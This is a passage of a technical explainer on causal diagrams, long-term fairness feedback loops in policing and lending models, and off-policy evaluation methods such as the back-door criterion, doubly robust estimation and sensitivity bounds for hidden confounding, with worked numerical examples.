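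The urn model of Ensign and colleagues can be interpreted as a causal diagram, though they do not draw one. The records at the start of a day have an arrow to that day's patrol. The patrol and the area's crime rate both have arrows to the incidents discovered, which have an arrow to the next day's records. Patrols have no arrow to crime itself, so the feedback changes the records but not the crime rate. A system that treats recorded crime as a measure of crime leaves out the arrow from patrols to discovered incidents.

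Residents also report crimes, and their reports do not depend on where the officer goes. In the model, these reports prevent a complete runaway but don't remove the error. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, with 3.69 incidents a day in the area with the most recorded crime and 2.36 in a randomly chosen one. In proportion to these rates, the first area should get 61% of the patrols. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, their formula gives it about 66%.

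Their proposed correction changes the data but not the prediction system. When the officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball and records the incident only if the two balls differ in colour. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. Without the correction, the daily chance of a new record is 9% for A and 1% for B. With it, the records include a tenth of the incidents discovered in A and nine-tenths of those in B, so the chance is 0.9% for each. In general, if p is A's share of patrols and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, the chances are p(1 − p)λ_A and p(1 − p)λ_B, so new records arrive in proportion to the crime rates. Survey statisticians use the same idea when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. The correction needs some patrols in both areas, since no records arrive if p is 0 or 1.

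In the Oakland data, the first area had 609 recorded incidents and the random one had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, although the ratio of estimated drug use was only about 1.6 to 1. In simulations using only discovered incidents, the uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol to the first area, while the corrected urn approached the right split. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles police used at the time, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of data. Its predictions varied wildly between runs. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right split.

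All of these results assume that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. Without this assumption, they expect the runaway feedback to remain, but their correction might not work. The diagram would then include the arrow from patrols to records, but the equation for reports would be wrong.

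### Fairness measures that change on deployment

Someone who includes these loops in a diagram may still leave out the influence of a decision on the outcome that a model predicts. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that a predictor can satisfy a fairness measure in its training data and fail it in use, even if the people do not change at all. Take people of one kind, and let μ₀ be their probability of a given outcome without a loan, μ₁ their probability with one, and π the share who get a loan. The observed rate of the outcome is

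(1 − π)μ₀ + πμ₁

A predictor is meant to inform decisions, so using it changes π. This changes the observed rate, and with it any measure that compares predictions with observed outcomes.

In the example, the outcome is becoming a homeowner. A low-income applicant has a 30% chance without a loan. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the chance to 81%. Before the predictor is in use, loan officers approve 30% of low-income applicants, so about 45% of low-income applicants become homeowners. The predictor uses only income and predicts that low-income applicants won't become homeowners, which is correct for about 55% of them in each group.

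Suppose the loan officers respond by approving 90% of low-income applicants in the disadvantaged group. About 76% of these applicants now become homeowners, so the prediction that they won't is correct for only 24% of them, while it is still correct for 55% in the other group. The predictor no longer has equal predictive values, meaning its predictions are not equally reliable for both groups. Yet the disparity appeared because loan officers helped the disadvantaged group, so a worse fairness score after deployment doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is worse off.

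Demographic parity doesn't change in this example because it compares predictions, not outcomes, and the predictions depend only on income. For the other measures, Mishler and Dalmasso recommend replacing the observed outcome with a counterfactual one, such as whether the applicant would become a homeowner without a loan. A change in lending doesn't affect that outcome. The bank's Y is already counterfactual, but nobody observes such an outcome for every applicant, so estimating it requires further assumptions.

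Their result also assumes that applicants' features and responses to loans stay the same after deployment. That is reasonable for the first cohort of applicants, but not for later cohorts if the bank's loans change the next year's scores. New scores change the predictions, so even demographic parity may not last, and the counterfactual measures may not either.

### When feedback reduces disparity

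So far, feedback has mostly made fairness rules look worse, but it can also help them. Hu and Chen's 2018 model of hiring imposes demographic parity in a temporary labour market that workers pass through before the permanent one. Liu and colleagues explain that this provably leads to an equitable long-term equilibrium in the permanent market, where the rule no longer applies.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the same fairness constraint can have opposite effects in different settings. Being accepted may help people become or stay qualified, which is called a "leg-up" effect, but easier acceptance may also give them less reason to qualify, which is called a "lack of motivation" effect. Imposing fairness helps only if the leg-up effect is stronger, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*. Including an arrow from decision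 to future qualification is therefore not enough to predict the result, because the arrow doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

Like Creager and colleagues, Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the score unchanged on average, and their lending result depends on it. They note that a refused application may in reality lower a credit score slightly, but much less than a default does. They also show how to include such an effect. In the first lending example, with group A at 18% of applicants, the averages become:

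| Average cost of a refusal | No rule | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +10.5 | −3 |
| 20 points | −5.5 | −7 |
| 40 points | −21.5 | −11 |

With no rule, the bank refuses 80% of group A, and with demographic parity it refuses 20%. Once a refusal lowers a person's score by more than 22.5 points, demographic parity is the better policy for the group, even though the bank still makes loans that lower people's scores. Liu and colleagues say that their results still hold after the change as long as a profit-maximising bank doesn't lower the group's average, but this condition fails in the last two rows.

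A refusal probably lowers a credit score by less than 22.5 points, but it may have a much larger effect on a person's wealth or willingness to apply again. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* (Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues) simulates applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals, or after seeing what happens to their peers. A refusal can also prompt people to improve. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes giving rejected people in each group the same chance of qualifying with a limited amount of effort. In one of its simulations, where rejected people improve less than in the main experiments, this rule reduces the long-term difference between the groups, while equal opportunity increases it.

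### What recent simulations add

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated a longer chain of feedback by training successive models on data that earlier models had generated or labelled. In one experiment with pictures of faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. Choosing training batches that represented every group reduced the harm. A developer who treats the training data as a fixed record of the world will omit the arrow from one model to the next model's training data.

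Parity may not last either. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two groups with equal advantages are equal on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly separates them for a while. If one group has a very small advantage through its social connections, the separation can become permanent. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca argue in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that a one-off correction on an online platform may fail because the loop that produced the disparity is still running. They add that fairness need not reduce performance. Equalising recommendations at every step may lower engagement at first, but keeping a balanced mix of users and creators can help the platform later.

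Eutopia, the 2026 lending simulator of Palit and colleagues, has a feedback loop that the model of Liu and colleagues lacks. People apply more often after the bank has approved members of their group and as their group becomes wealthier. The simulation has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men start out wealthier. Palit and colleagues compared a bank that penalises differences in acceptance among creditworthy applicants with one that penalises differences in average wealth.

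| What the bank pursues | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain relative to women's | Total profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 1,181 | 4.67 | 7.50 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 1,087 | 3.98 | 7.44 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 47 | 1.05 | 4.91 |

The equal-opportunity bank soon met its target. The penalty then had no effect, and the bank behaved almost like one that sought only profit. Men ended up making four times as many applications as women and receiving four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each period fell from a peak of 5–7% to 1.8%. Equal opportunity compares only people who apply, so it leaves out the women who had stopped applying.

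Palit and colleagues also tested a bank whose learning method ignores its own influence on who applies. In five of six fairness settings, the bank ended up approving almost everyone, and the wealth gap stayed above 3,000. A method that took this influence into account usually did much better, although its gap was also above 3,000 in one setting. Treating all applicants alike did not equalise wealth, because men applied more often.

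In the earlier simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, seeking profit alone did not harm the disadvantaged group, but in Eutopia it did about as much harm as equal opportunity. Eutopia also treats defaults differently from the model of Liu and colleagues, in which a default lowers the borrower's credit score by 150 points, so lending too much can hurt a group. In Eutopia, a borrower who defaults loses no wealth, so a loan can never make anyone poorer. The harm that Liu and colleagues warn about therefore cannot occur there, and results from Eutopia that favor spreading loans widely may not carry over to a world where default harms borrowers.

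Other simulators have the same limitation. *FairSense* (2025) simulates lending, policing and opioid risk scoring for patients. It takes its assumptions about each setting from existing studies and describes its results as "what-if" analysis. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a typical study proposes a model of how a particular setting changes, shows that a policy is unfair in that model, and then suggests a fairer one. Whether the fairer policy would work elsewhere depends on how closely the real setting follows the model, which simulation alone cannot test.

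## How does the diagram show whether old data can evaluate a new policy?

Unlike a simulation, whose equations the researcher chooses, a bank's records come from the real world, but they show the results of its old lending rule. Whether we can use them to evaluate a new rule depends partly on the causal diagram. Bareinboim and colleagues call the effect of a policy identifiable if all models that fit the diagram and produce the same records imply the same effect. If two such models imply different effects, collecting more records under the old policy won't show which is right.

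### The back-door criterion

The back-door criterion is a test for identification. It applies to a decision, an outcome and a set of recorded variables that the analyst plans to adjust for, which means comparing only people who have the same values of them. The set passes if:

- it contains nothing that the decision influences, and
- it blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between the decision and the outcome that has an arrow into the decision.

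A path can follow arrows in either direction. Adjusting for a variable on a path normally blocks the path. The exception is a collider, a variable that both neighbouring arrows on the path point to. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst adjusts for it.

In the lending diagram of Creager and colleagues, group A has arrows to the score X, the decision T and repayment Y. The score also has arrows to T and Y. The bank's profit u depends on T and Y, and is zero if there is no loan. Four back-door paths run from T to u without passing through a collider:

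- T ← X → Y → u
- T ← A → Y → u
- T ← A → X → Y → u
- T ← X ← A → Y → u

The analyst needs to adjust for both the score X and the group A, because adjusting for X blocks every path except the second, and adjusting for A blocks every path except the first. Suppose the bank is stricter with one group, and members of that group repay more often than others with the same score. The borrowers at each score are then not typical of the applicants at that score, so adjusting for the score alone gives the wrong answer. In the paper by Liu and colleagues, both groups have the same repayment probability at each score, so there is no arrow from A to Y and adjusting for X is enough. The probabilities differ in the code for that paper, which Creager and colleagues follow.

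Adding next year's score, X′, would break the first condition. Among applicants with a score of 600 this year, those who get a loan have 675 or 450 next year, and those who are refused still have 600. The two groups therefore have no applicants with the same X′ to compare.

If the set {X, A} passes, the average profit per applicant under a new policy π is

E[u | do(π)] = Σ P(x, a) π(x, a) E[u | T = 1, x, a]

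The sum runs over all combinations of score and group, and π(x, a) is the probability that the new policy accepts a person with that score and group. Everything else on the right-hand side comes from the old records. No such formula is available if loan officers acted on unrecorded impressions that also predict repayment, because no recorded variable blocks the path through those impressions. Standard off-policy estimates are then biased, as da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

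Failing the test doesn't always make the records useless. Suppose a hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome, but the decision works only through a recorded intermediate step, W, which the hidden factor doesn't influence directly. The "front-door" formula then gives the average outcome if everyone received decision t:

Σ_w P(w | t) Σ_t′ E[Y | w, t′] P(t′)

More generally, Bareinboim and colleagues describe three rules, known as the do-calculus, for turning statements about interventions into statements about records. If no sequence of these rules produces a formula that uses only the records, the diagram doesn't identify the effect.

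### Decisions that repeat

Repeated decisions create a problem that a single decision doesn't have. Suppose all applicants start with the same score, and in the first year the bank lends to half of them at random. Of those who get a loan, 80% have a high score in the second year, compared with 50% of the others. The bank then lends to 90% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers. Among these borrowers, 90% of the high scorers and 50% of the low scorers repay. What share would repay the second loan if the bank lent to everyone in both years?

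| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Look only at people who got both loans | 0.89 |
| Adjust for the second-year score, using its distribution among all applicants | 0.76 |
| Adjust for it, using its distribution among people who got the first loan | 0.82 |

The last answer, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, is correct. The first is too high because the bank favoured high scorers in the second year. The second is too low because the first loan raised people's scores, and it leaves out that part of the loan's benefit. The second-year score is a cause of the second decision but an effect of the first, so the analyst has to adjust for it when studying the second decision but not when studying the first.

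The sequential back-door criterion deals with this by taking the decisions one at a time. For each decision, the history recorded up to that point must block every back-door path from that decision to the outcome. The analyst checks this in a diagram where all later decisions follow the new policy, so the only arrows into them come from variables that policy uses.

The Fair-MDP passes if the records contain each person's group and all their scores and decisions, because the current score and the group are the only direct causes of each decision. If the records omit the group, the Fair-MDP can fail, because the group may affect both the decision and the next score.

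Many researchers instead assume "no unmeasured confounders", meaning that the records include every direct cause of each decision and that the remaining noise in the decisions is independent of all other noise. This assumption implies the sequential criterion but is stricter than necessary. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a hidden factor affects both the decision and the person's state in each of two rounds, so the assumption fails. The criterion still holds because adjusting for the first state blocks every back-door path to the reward. Reweighting the records therefore correctly estimates the new policy's average reward as 0.9.

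### Three estimators

Even when the new policy's value can be identified from the old records, the analyst still has to estimate it from a limited number of people. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, half have low scores and repay with probability 0.5, and half have high scores and repay with probability 0.9. If the bank gains 1 on a repayment and loses 4 on a default, the average loan earns −1.5 from a low scorer and +0.5 from a high scorer. The old policy made 50 loans to low scorers and 450 to high scorers, for an average profit of 0.30 per loan. Accepting everyone would lose an average of 0.50 per loan.

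There are three standard ways to estimate the second figure from records of the old policy. For applicant i:

- πᵢ is 1 if the new policy would accept the applicant, and 0 if not
- Tᵢ is 1 if the old policy did accept them, and 0 if not
- uᵢ is the profit on the loan, if there was one
- fᵢ is the estimated profit on a loan to someone with this score and group
- eᵢ is the estimated probability that the old policy would accept such a person, known as the propensity score

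With n applicants, the estimators are:

- Regression: (1/n) Σ πᵢfᵢ
- Inverse propensity: (1/n) Σ πᵢTᵢuᵢ / eᵢ
- Doubly robust: (1/n) Σ πᵢ[fᵢ + Tᵢ(uᵢ − fᵢ) / eᵢ]

Regression uses past borrowers to predict the profit on each loan the new policy would make. Inverse-propensity weighting instead reweights the recorded profits. It counts each low-score borrower ten times, because the old policy accepted only one in ten, and each high-score borrower 1.11 times. The total is 50 × 10 × (−1.5) + 450 × 1.11 × 0.5 = −500, or −0.50 per applicant, which is correct.

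The doubly robust estimator starts with the regression's predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors. It needs only one of the two models to be right. To see this, suppose a careless analyst ignores the score and gives everyone the same values: the average profit on past loans (+0.30) for f, or the overall acceptance rate (0.5) for e. The estimates for accepting everyone are then:

| Which model is right | Regression | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust |
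|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Only the acceptance model | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Only the profit model | −0.50 | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| Neither | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

If both models are right, the doubly robust estimator is also somewhat more precise than weighting alone. With 1,000 applicants, its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is about 0.18, compared with 0.21 for weighting alone.

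### Why overlap matters

All of these calculations rely on the 50 low scorers who got loans. If the old policy had refused every low scorer, their propensity score would be zero, and the inverse-propensity formula would divide by zero. The problem goes beyond the formula, because the records would be consistent with any repayment probability among low scorers, so the profit from accepting everyone could be anywhere between −1.75 and +0.75. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from high scorers.

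Off-policy evaluation therefore requires overlap, which means that every kind of person must have had some chance of receiving each decision the new policy would make for them. If that chance was very small, the estimate will be imprecise. For example, if the old policy had accepted 1% of low scorers instead of 10%, the standard error of inverse-propensity weighting would rise from 0.21 to about 0.65, which is larger than the loss being estimated.

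Repeated decisions make the problem worse because the weights multiply across rounds. If the bank accepts a low scorer with probability 0.1 each year, only one in 100,000 people who stay low scorers will get a loan five years in a row. An estimate of what would happen under a policy of always lending would have to use that person's record to represent all the others.

Overlap can also conflict with the back-door criterion. A bank whose software decides only by score and group knows that no hidden factor influenced its decisions, but a strict threshold leaves no overlap. Loan officers may treat two people with the same score differently, which creates overlap, but their reasons may be unrecorded and also predict repayment. Adding some randomness to the decisions solves both problems, but the bank will then make some bad loans and refuse some applicants by chance.

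Even with overlap, the old loans must resemble the new ones. If the new policy charges a higher interest rate, old repayments may not predict new ones well. People may also turn down what they are offered. *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Zhou, 2023) studies policies that can only recommend a treatment, including cases where overlap may fail and the policy must meet a fairness constraint.

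### The experiment

Creager and colleagues tested off-policy evaluation on simulated loans, using the lending model of Liu and colleagues with the same gain and loss per loan as in the example above. The old policy had a threshold of 620 for both groups. To create overlap, they reversed each decision with probability 0.1, so the bank lent to 90% of people above the threshold and 10% of those below it.

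They generated 13 datasets of 10,000 applicants each. They fitted the models on 11 of these to show how much the estimates varied, chose a policy on another, and tested it on the last. Both the acceptance model and the repayment model used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. They compared the regression estimator with the doubly robust one for new thresholds from 300 to 845, in steps of 5. The simulator let them calculate the true profit of each policy.

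The doubly robust estimator had lower error in both groups across the range of thresholds. The regression estimator had high error at low thresholds, which Creager and colleagues attribute to the small number of loans to people with low scores. Estimates of the change in borrowers' scores gave similar results.

They also used the estimators to search for a good policy. The aim was to maximise

profit − λ × (disparity in equal opportunity)

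The weight λ ranged from 0 to 0.9. Each group had 110 possible thresholds, which gave 12,100 policies to compare. Creager and colleagues picked the policy with the highest estimated value, then used the simulator to find its true value. The doubly robust estimator led to better policies.

### Did causal reasoning make the difference?

Creager and colleagues compare regression with another estimator that adjusts for the same variables, X and A. If these variables satisfy the back-door criterion, both methods estimate a causal effect. Yet Creager and colleagues describe regression as a natural baseline "in the absence of causal reasoning", call it the "naive baseline" in the shorter case study, and credit the other estimator's improvement to its fuller use of causal reasoning. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2024) lists regression, under the name "direct method", among the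 three standard ways to estimate a policy's value, which it calls a causal quantity. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that weighting and a regression-based method give the same answer in principle, even over many rounds.

The two estimators can still differ in practice. *The Causal Learning of Retail Delinquency* (2021), which also concerns lending, separates bias due to confounding from bias due to the regression itself, which depends on things like the sample size and the choice of model. In the simulated data, adjusting for X and A removes all the confounding, so confounding can't explain why one estimator did better.

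A poor fit at low scores is a more likely explanation. The old policy lent mostly to people above 620, so they had the most influence on the shape of the repayment curve, and the estimates for low scorers depended heavily on that shape. The doubly robust estimator could correct those estimates by giving extra weight to the few low scorers who got loans. This would help even an analyst who happened to adjust for the right variables without drawing a diagram.

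Double robustness doesn't guarantee the improvement either. The true acceptance probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at a score of 620, which a logistic curve in the score can't reproduce, so the acceptance model was wrong. The repayment model probably was too. If so, this experiment falls in the last row of the table above, where the estimator has no guarantee, and the improvement might not appear in another experiment.

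Creager and colleagues list three steps in their causal method: recognise that profit is a causal quantity, use the diagram to find variables that satisfy the back-door criterion, and apply a specialised estimator. The first two steps justify the regression as much as the doubly robust estimator, so the experiment tests only the third. To test the value of the diagram, they could have kept the estimator the same and changed the variables, for example by leaving out group in data where the old policy treated the groups differently. Their old policy used one threshold for everyone, so the score alone blocks every back-door path, and the analyst needs group only to evaluate results or thresholds that differ between groups. Replacing the logistic curve with a more flexible one would have shown how much of the error came from a poor fit.

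### Averages over different people

The comparison has another problem, at least as the formulas are printed. The regression formula averages over the people the new policy accepts, while the doubly robust formula averages over all applicants. In the population of 1,000, a policy of accepting only high scorers earns +0.50 per accepted applicant but +0.25 per applicant. Both figures are correct, but comparing them would show an error of 0.25 even if both models were perfect.

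This mismatch can't explain the regression's errors at the lowest thresholds, where the new policy accepts almost everyone and the two averages are nearly the same. It would matter most at high thresholds. A bank that lent only to people with scores above 800 might earn close to +1 per loan, but far less per applicant because it would make so few loans. One of the two estimators would then have a very large error. The scales of the error plots in the shorter case study reach only about 0.5 for one group and 0.25 for the other, so the code probably used the same average for both estimators, even if the printed formulas use different ones.

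Which average is right depends on the purpose. Creager and colleagues define the bank's profit as an average over all applicants, as in the doubly robust formula. But to estimate equal opportunity, they need the acceptance rate of people who would repay, which Bayes' rule gives as

(repayment rate among accepted applicants) × (acceptance rate) / (share of all applicants who would repay)

They estimate the repayment rate among accepted applicants with whichever of the two estimators they are testing. If the new policy accepts only high scorers, that rate is 0.9, and the correct calculation is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.64. Averaging over all applicants would count refused applicants as zeros, which would lower the repayment rate to 0.45 and the result to 0.32, half the true value. An analyst who uses the doubly robust formula must therefore divide its result by the new policy's acceptance rate before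 using it in this calculation.

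## How does off-policy evaluation fail when the diagram is wrong?

An analyst uses the back-door criterion to choose which variables in a diagram to adjust for. If the diagram is missing an arrow, adjusting for those variables may still give a wrong estimate. Creager and colleagues tested how their lending results change when an equation is wrong, but they note that these tests don't cover wrong causal structure. That is a separate problem, because fitting a more flexible curve or collecting a larger sample doesn't correct a wrong arrow.

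### A confounder that nobody recorded

In the earlier population of 1,000 applicants, half repay with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.9, and their credit scores show which is which. Suppose instead that everyone has the same score. Only the loan officer can tell the two kinds apart, by interviewing them, and the interview isn't recorded. The officer accepts 10% of the applicants who make a poor impression and 90% of those who make a good one.

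The true diagram contains the back-door path T ← U → Y, where U is the officer's impression. The analyst doesn't know about the impression, so the analyst's diagram omits U, and adjusting for the score seems enough.

Lending to everyone would lose 0.50 per applicant, but off-policy evaluation predicts a profit of 0.30. The records contain 500 loans with an average profit of +0.30. Since all applicants have the same recorded features, a regression predicts +0.30 for each of them. The bank accepted half of the applicants, so inverse-propensity weighting counts each borrower twice and also gives +0.30. The doubly robust estimator gives the same result because its two models rely on the same incomplete records.

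Nothing in the data reveals the error. If the bank had tossed a coin for each applicant, and every applicant repaid with probability 0.86, the records would look the same and +0.30 would be correct. More data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. The 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.45 with 1,000 applicants, and from about 0.285 to 0.315 with 100,000.

### Feedback left out

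In the second error, the records contain every relevant variable, but the analyst forgets that one decision affects the next. Suppose 10,000 people all start with a high score. In round one, the bank lends to a random 10% of them. A tenth of these borrowers default, which gives them a low score in round two. Everyone else keeps a high score. In round two, the bank lends to 90% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers. As before, the average loan earns 0.5 when made to a high scorer and loses 1.5 when made to a low scorer.

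The true diagram includes T₁ → X₂, the arrow from the first decision to the second score. An analyst who leaves it out takes the round-two scores as given and weights only the round-two decisions. To estimate what lending to everyone in both rounds would earn in round two, the analyst should instead weight whole sequences of decisions, by keeping only people who got both loans and dividing by the probability of getting both.

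| Method | Round-two borrowers used | Weight | Total profit after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 8,910 high scorers | 1.11 | +4,950 |
| | 10 low scorers | 10 | −150 |
| Whole sequence | 810 high scorers | 11.11 | +4,500 |
| | 10 low scorers | 100 | −1,500 |

The one-step estimate is 4,800 / 10,000 = 0.48 per person, and the whole-sequence estimate is 3,000 / 10,000 = 0.30. The whole-sequence estimate is correct, because lending to everyone in round one would give 10% of people a low score, not 1%. The one-step estimate is what the bank would earn per person if it started lending to everyone only in round two.

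The corrected estimate is less precise than the one-step estimate. Its standard error is about 0.105 rather than 0.018, mainly because ten low scorers now represent 1,000 people. Longer sequences make the loss of precision much worse. If the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, each extra round would halve the number of people whose history matches the new policy and double the weight on those who remain. After H rounds, the variance of the weights is 2ᴴ − 1, which is 3 after two rounds and 1,023 after ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a similar example, in which 21 of 40 simulated datasets contained no ten-round history that matched the new policy throughout.

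The survey also simulates a programme of home visits to families, in which the variance of the weights rises from 2.8 over four rounds to 5.8 billion over 64. With 500 families and 64 rounds, the typical error of whole-sequence weighting is 2.8 times the true value. Weighting people by how often each policy would lead to their current state, rather than by their whole history, reduces the error to 13% of the true value. But this works only if the recorded state captures everything in the past that matters. In the Fair-MDP, for example, the state would have to include the person's group. When old data cover a new policy poorly, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) advises analysts to report an interval and delay deployment until they can collect more data.

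### Adjusting for a consequence

An analyst who worries about confounding may adjust for every variable on record, including some that the decision itself changed, which can hide a real effect. In the earlier two-year example, the bank gives a first loan to a random half of applicants, and the loan raises their chance of a high score in the second year from 50% to 80%. If everyone got a first loan, 82% would repay the second loan, compared with 70% if nobody did.

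The first loan affects later repayment only through the path T₁ → X₂ → Y₂. Adjusting for X₂ blocks that path, because the first loan makes no difference among people with the same second-year score. The analyst would therefore estimate 76% for both policies and conclude that the first loan does not affect later repayment.

The same mistake can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose the first loan doesn't affect later repayment. Half the applicants have a steady job, which the records omit. Those with a steady job repay a later loan with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.5. In the second year, a person has a high score if they got a first loan or have a steady job. The diagram is T₁ → X₂ ← U → Y₂, where U is the job, so X₂ is a collider.

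Because the bank chose the first borrowers at random, a simple comparison correctly shows 70% repayment with or without a first loan. But among high scorers, 70% of the first borrowers repay, compared with 90% of the others, who all have steady jobs, so the first loan seems to reduce repayment by 20 percentage points. An analyst can make this mistake without adjusting for anything if the dataset contains only people who still have a high score.

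Ignoring later measurements can also mislead the evaluation when they guide later decisions. In the home-visit simulation, families in greater need get more visits. When the final outcome was regressed on the number of visits without adjusting for need, the estimated effect of visits was harmful in every run with 10,000 families, so the resulting policy was to make no visits. This policy achieved 81% of the best possible result, while visiting every family at every stage would have achieved 94%. Working backwards through the decisions, and adjusting each one only for what came before it, found the best policy.

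### The confounded Markov decision process

Researchers have mostly studied the first of these errors, because an analyst cannot adjust for something nobody recorded. They usually model it as a confounded Markov decision process, in which a hidden factor U can influence the decision, the reward and the next state in each round. The diagram shows this with dashed two-headed arrows between the decision and the reward, and between the decision and the next state. The new policy can use only the recorded state.

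Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the difference between seeing and doing in this model as follows, for state s, action a and reward R:

- seeing: E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)
- doing: E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

The calculations for seeing and doing differ only in the last factor. In the bank's records, 90% of borrowers made a good impression, so the result for seeing is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = +0.30. Among all applicants, only 50% made a good impression, so the result for doing is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.50.

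Over many rounds, an error in predicting the next state affects every later prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* illustrates this with engines that wear out at different speeds depending on an unrecorded grade. The old operator was more likely to keep the fast-wearing engines. Kept engines therefore deteriorated with probability 0.6 in the records, but the probability would be 0.5 if the operator kept every engine. Using 0.6 instead of 0.5 lowered the estimated long-run value of the new policy from 5.34 to 4.74.

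The model usually assumes that the hidden factor U is drawn afresh each round and depends at most on the current state. This may be reasonable for a passing mood, but not for an applicant's reliability, which lasts for years. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) studies what might have happened to a person under a different policy when the hidden factor stays the same throughout their history.

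### Bounds on hidden confounding

One response is to calculate a range instead of a single estimate. The marginal sensitivity model limits how much hidden factors can affect decisions. If an applicant's probability of acceptance based on the records alone is e, the odds of acceptance are e/(1 − e). The model assumes that knowing the hidden factors would multiply or divide these odds by at most Λ. If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

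In the bank's case, the odds from the records are 1 to 1. With a limit of Λ, refused applicants would default at most Λ times as often as borrowers, 14% of whom defaulted, and would repay at least 1/Λ times as often. The same limits apply in the other direction. This gives the following ranges for the profit from lending to everyone:

| Λ | Possible chance of acceptance, given the impression | Profit per applicant |
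|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | −0.05 to +0.48 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.40 to +0.53 |
| 9 | 0.10 to 0.90 | −1.61 to +0.61 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | −1.85 to +0.65 |

The correct value of Λ is 9, because the officer accepts 10% of one kind of applicant and 90% of the other. An analyst who chose 3 would get a range that excludes the true figure of −0.50. At 9, the range includes the true figure but is too wide to show whether lending to everyone would make money. The table is still useful because it shows that the profit is no longer certain once Λ exceeds about 1.9.

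The records alone cannot determine Λ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests leaving out each recorded variable in turn, measuring how much the estimated odds change, and assuming that the hidden factor matters about as much. This would fail badly for the bank because everyone has the same score, so leaving it out changes nothing and the method would give a Λ of 1.

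For an American job-training study, Jin and colleagues had a better benchmark, because the programme had randomised eligibility. They chose the smallest Λ for which their lower bound was no higher than the one implied by the randomisation. A standard method that assumes no hidden confounding recommended training nearly everyone. As Jin and colleagues allowed for more confounding, their method became more selective and favoured people with more education but lower past earnings.

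They also studied Head Start, an American preschool programme. The standard method produced a policy of enrolling no children, while theirs produced one that gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education. Allowing for hidden confounding therefore doesn't always mean treating fewer people, because hidden factors can distort the estimated outcomes of children who stay out as well as those who enrol.

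Bounds are harder to use when decisions repeat. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Namkoong and colleagues (2020) used a related limit, Γ, on the ratio of the odds for two people with the same records but different hidden factors. For the bank, Γ would be 81, since the odds are 9 to 1 for one kind of applicant and 1 to 9 for the other. If hidden factors can affect every decision, the bounds widen exponentially with the number of rounds. In their applications, the bounds became uninformative at a Γ of about 1.5. If hidden factors could affect only one known decision, some conclusions held even with Γ above 5.

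Later methods handle long horizons by assuming a new hidden factor in each round. Bruns-Smith applied one to hospital records of sepsis patients, with Λ between 1.4 and 2.5. The recommended treatment shifted from mostly fluids towards drugs that raise blood pressure.

### Proxy variables

A second response uses recorded variables that are noisy signs of the hidden factor. Suppose the bank knows whether each applicant arrived on time for the interview, and whether they pay their phone bills on time. Each is true of 80% of those who make a good impression and 20% of those who make a poor one. The loan officer never sees the phone bills. Among the 500 borrowers, the averages are:

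| Borrowers | Pay phone bills on time | Repay the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 370 who were on time for the interview | 78.4% | 88.9% |
| 130 who were late | 61.5% | 77.7% |

Between the two rows, the share who pay their phone bills on time falls by 16.8 points and loan repayment falls by 11.2, so repayment falls by two-thirds of a point for each one-point fall in on-time phone payment. Among all 1,000 applicants, 50% pay their phone bills on time, which is 11.5 points below the late borrowers. The predicted repayment rate for all applicants is therefore 77.7 − 7.7 = 70%, which gives the correct profit of −0.50. The function that connects phone bills to loan repayment is called a bridge function, and the bank can calculate it without learning the officer's impressions.

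This works only under further assumptions about missing arrows. Among people who make the same impression, punctuality must be unrelated to repayment, and phone bills must be unrelated to both punctuality and the loan decision. If punctual people also repay more often for reasons that the officer doesn't notice, the slope will be wrong. The proxies must also be informative enough. If phone bills had little to do with the impression, the first column would barely change between rows, and small random errors would greatly affect the slope. Two yes-or-no proxies generally can't correct for a hidden factor with three or more relevant values.

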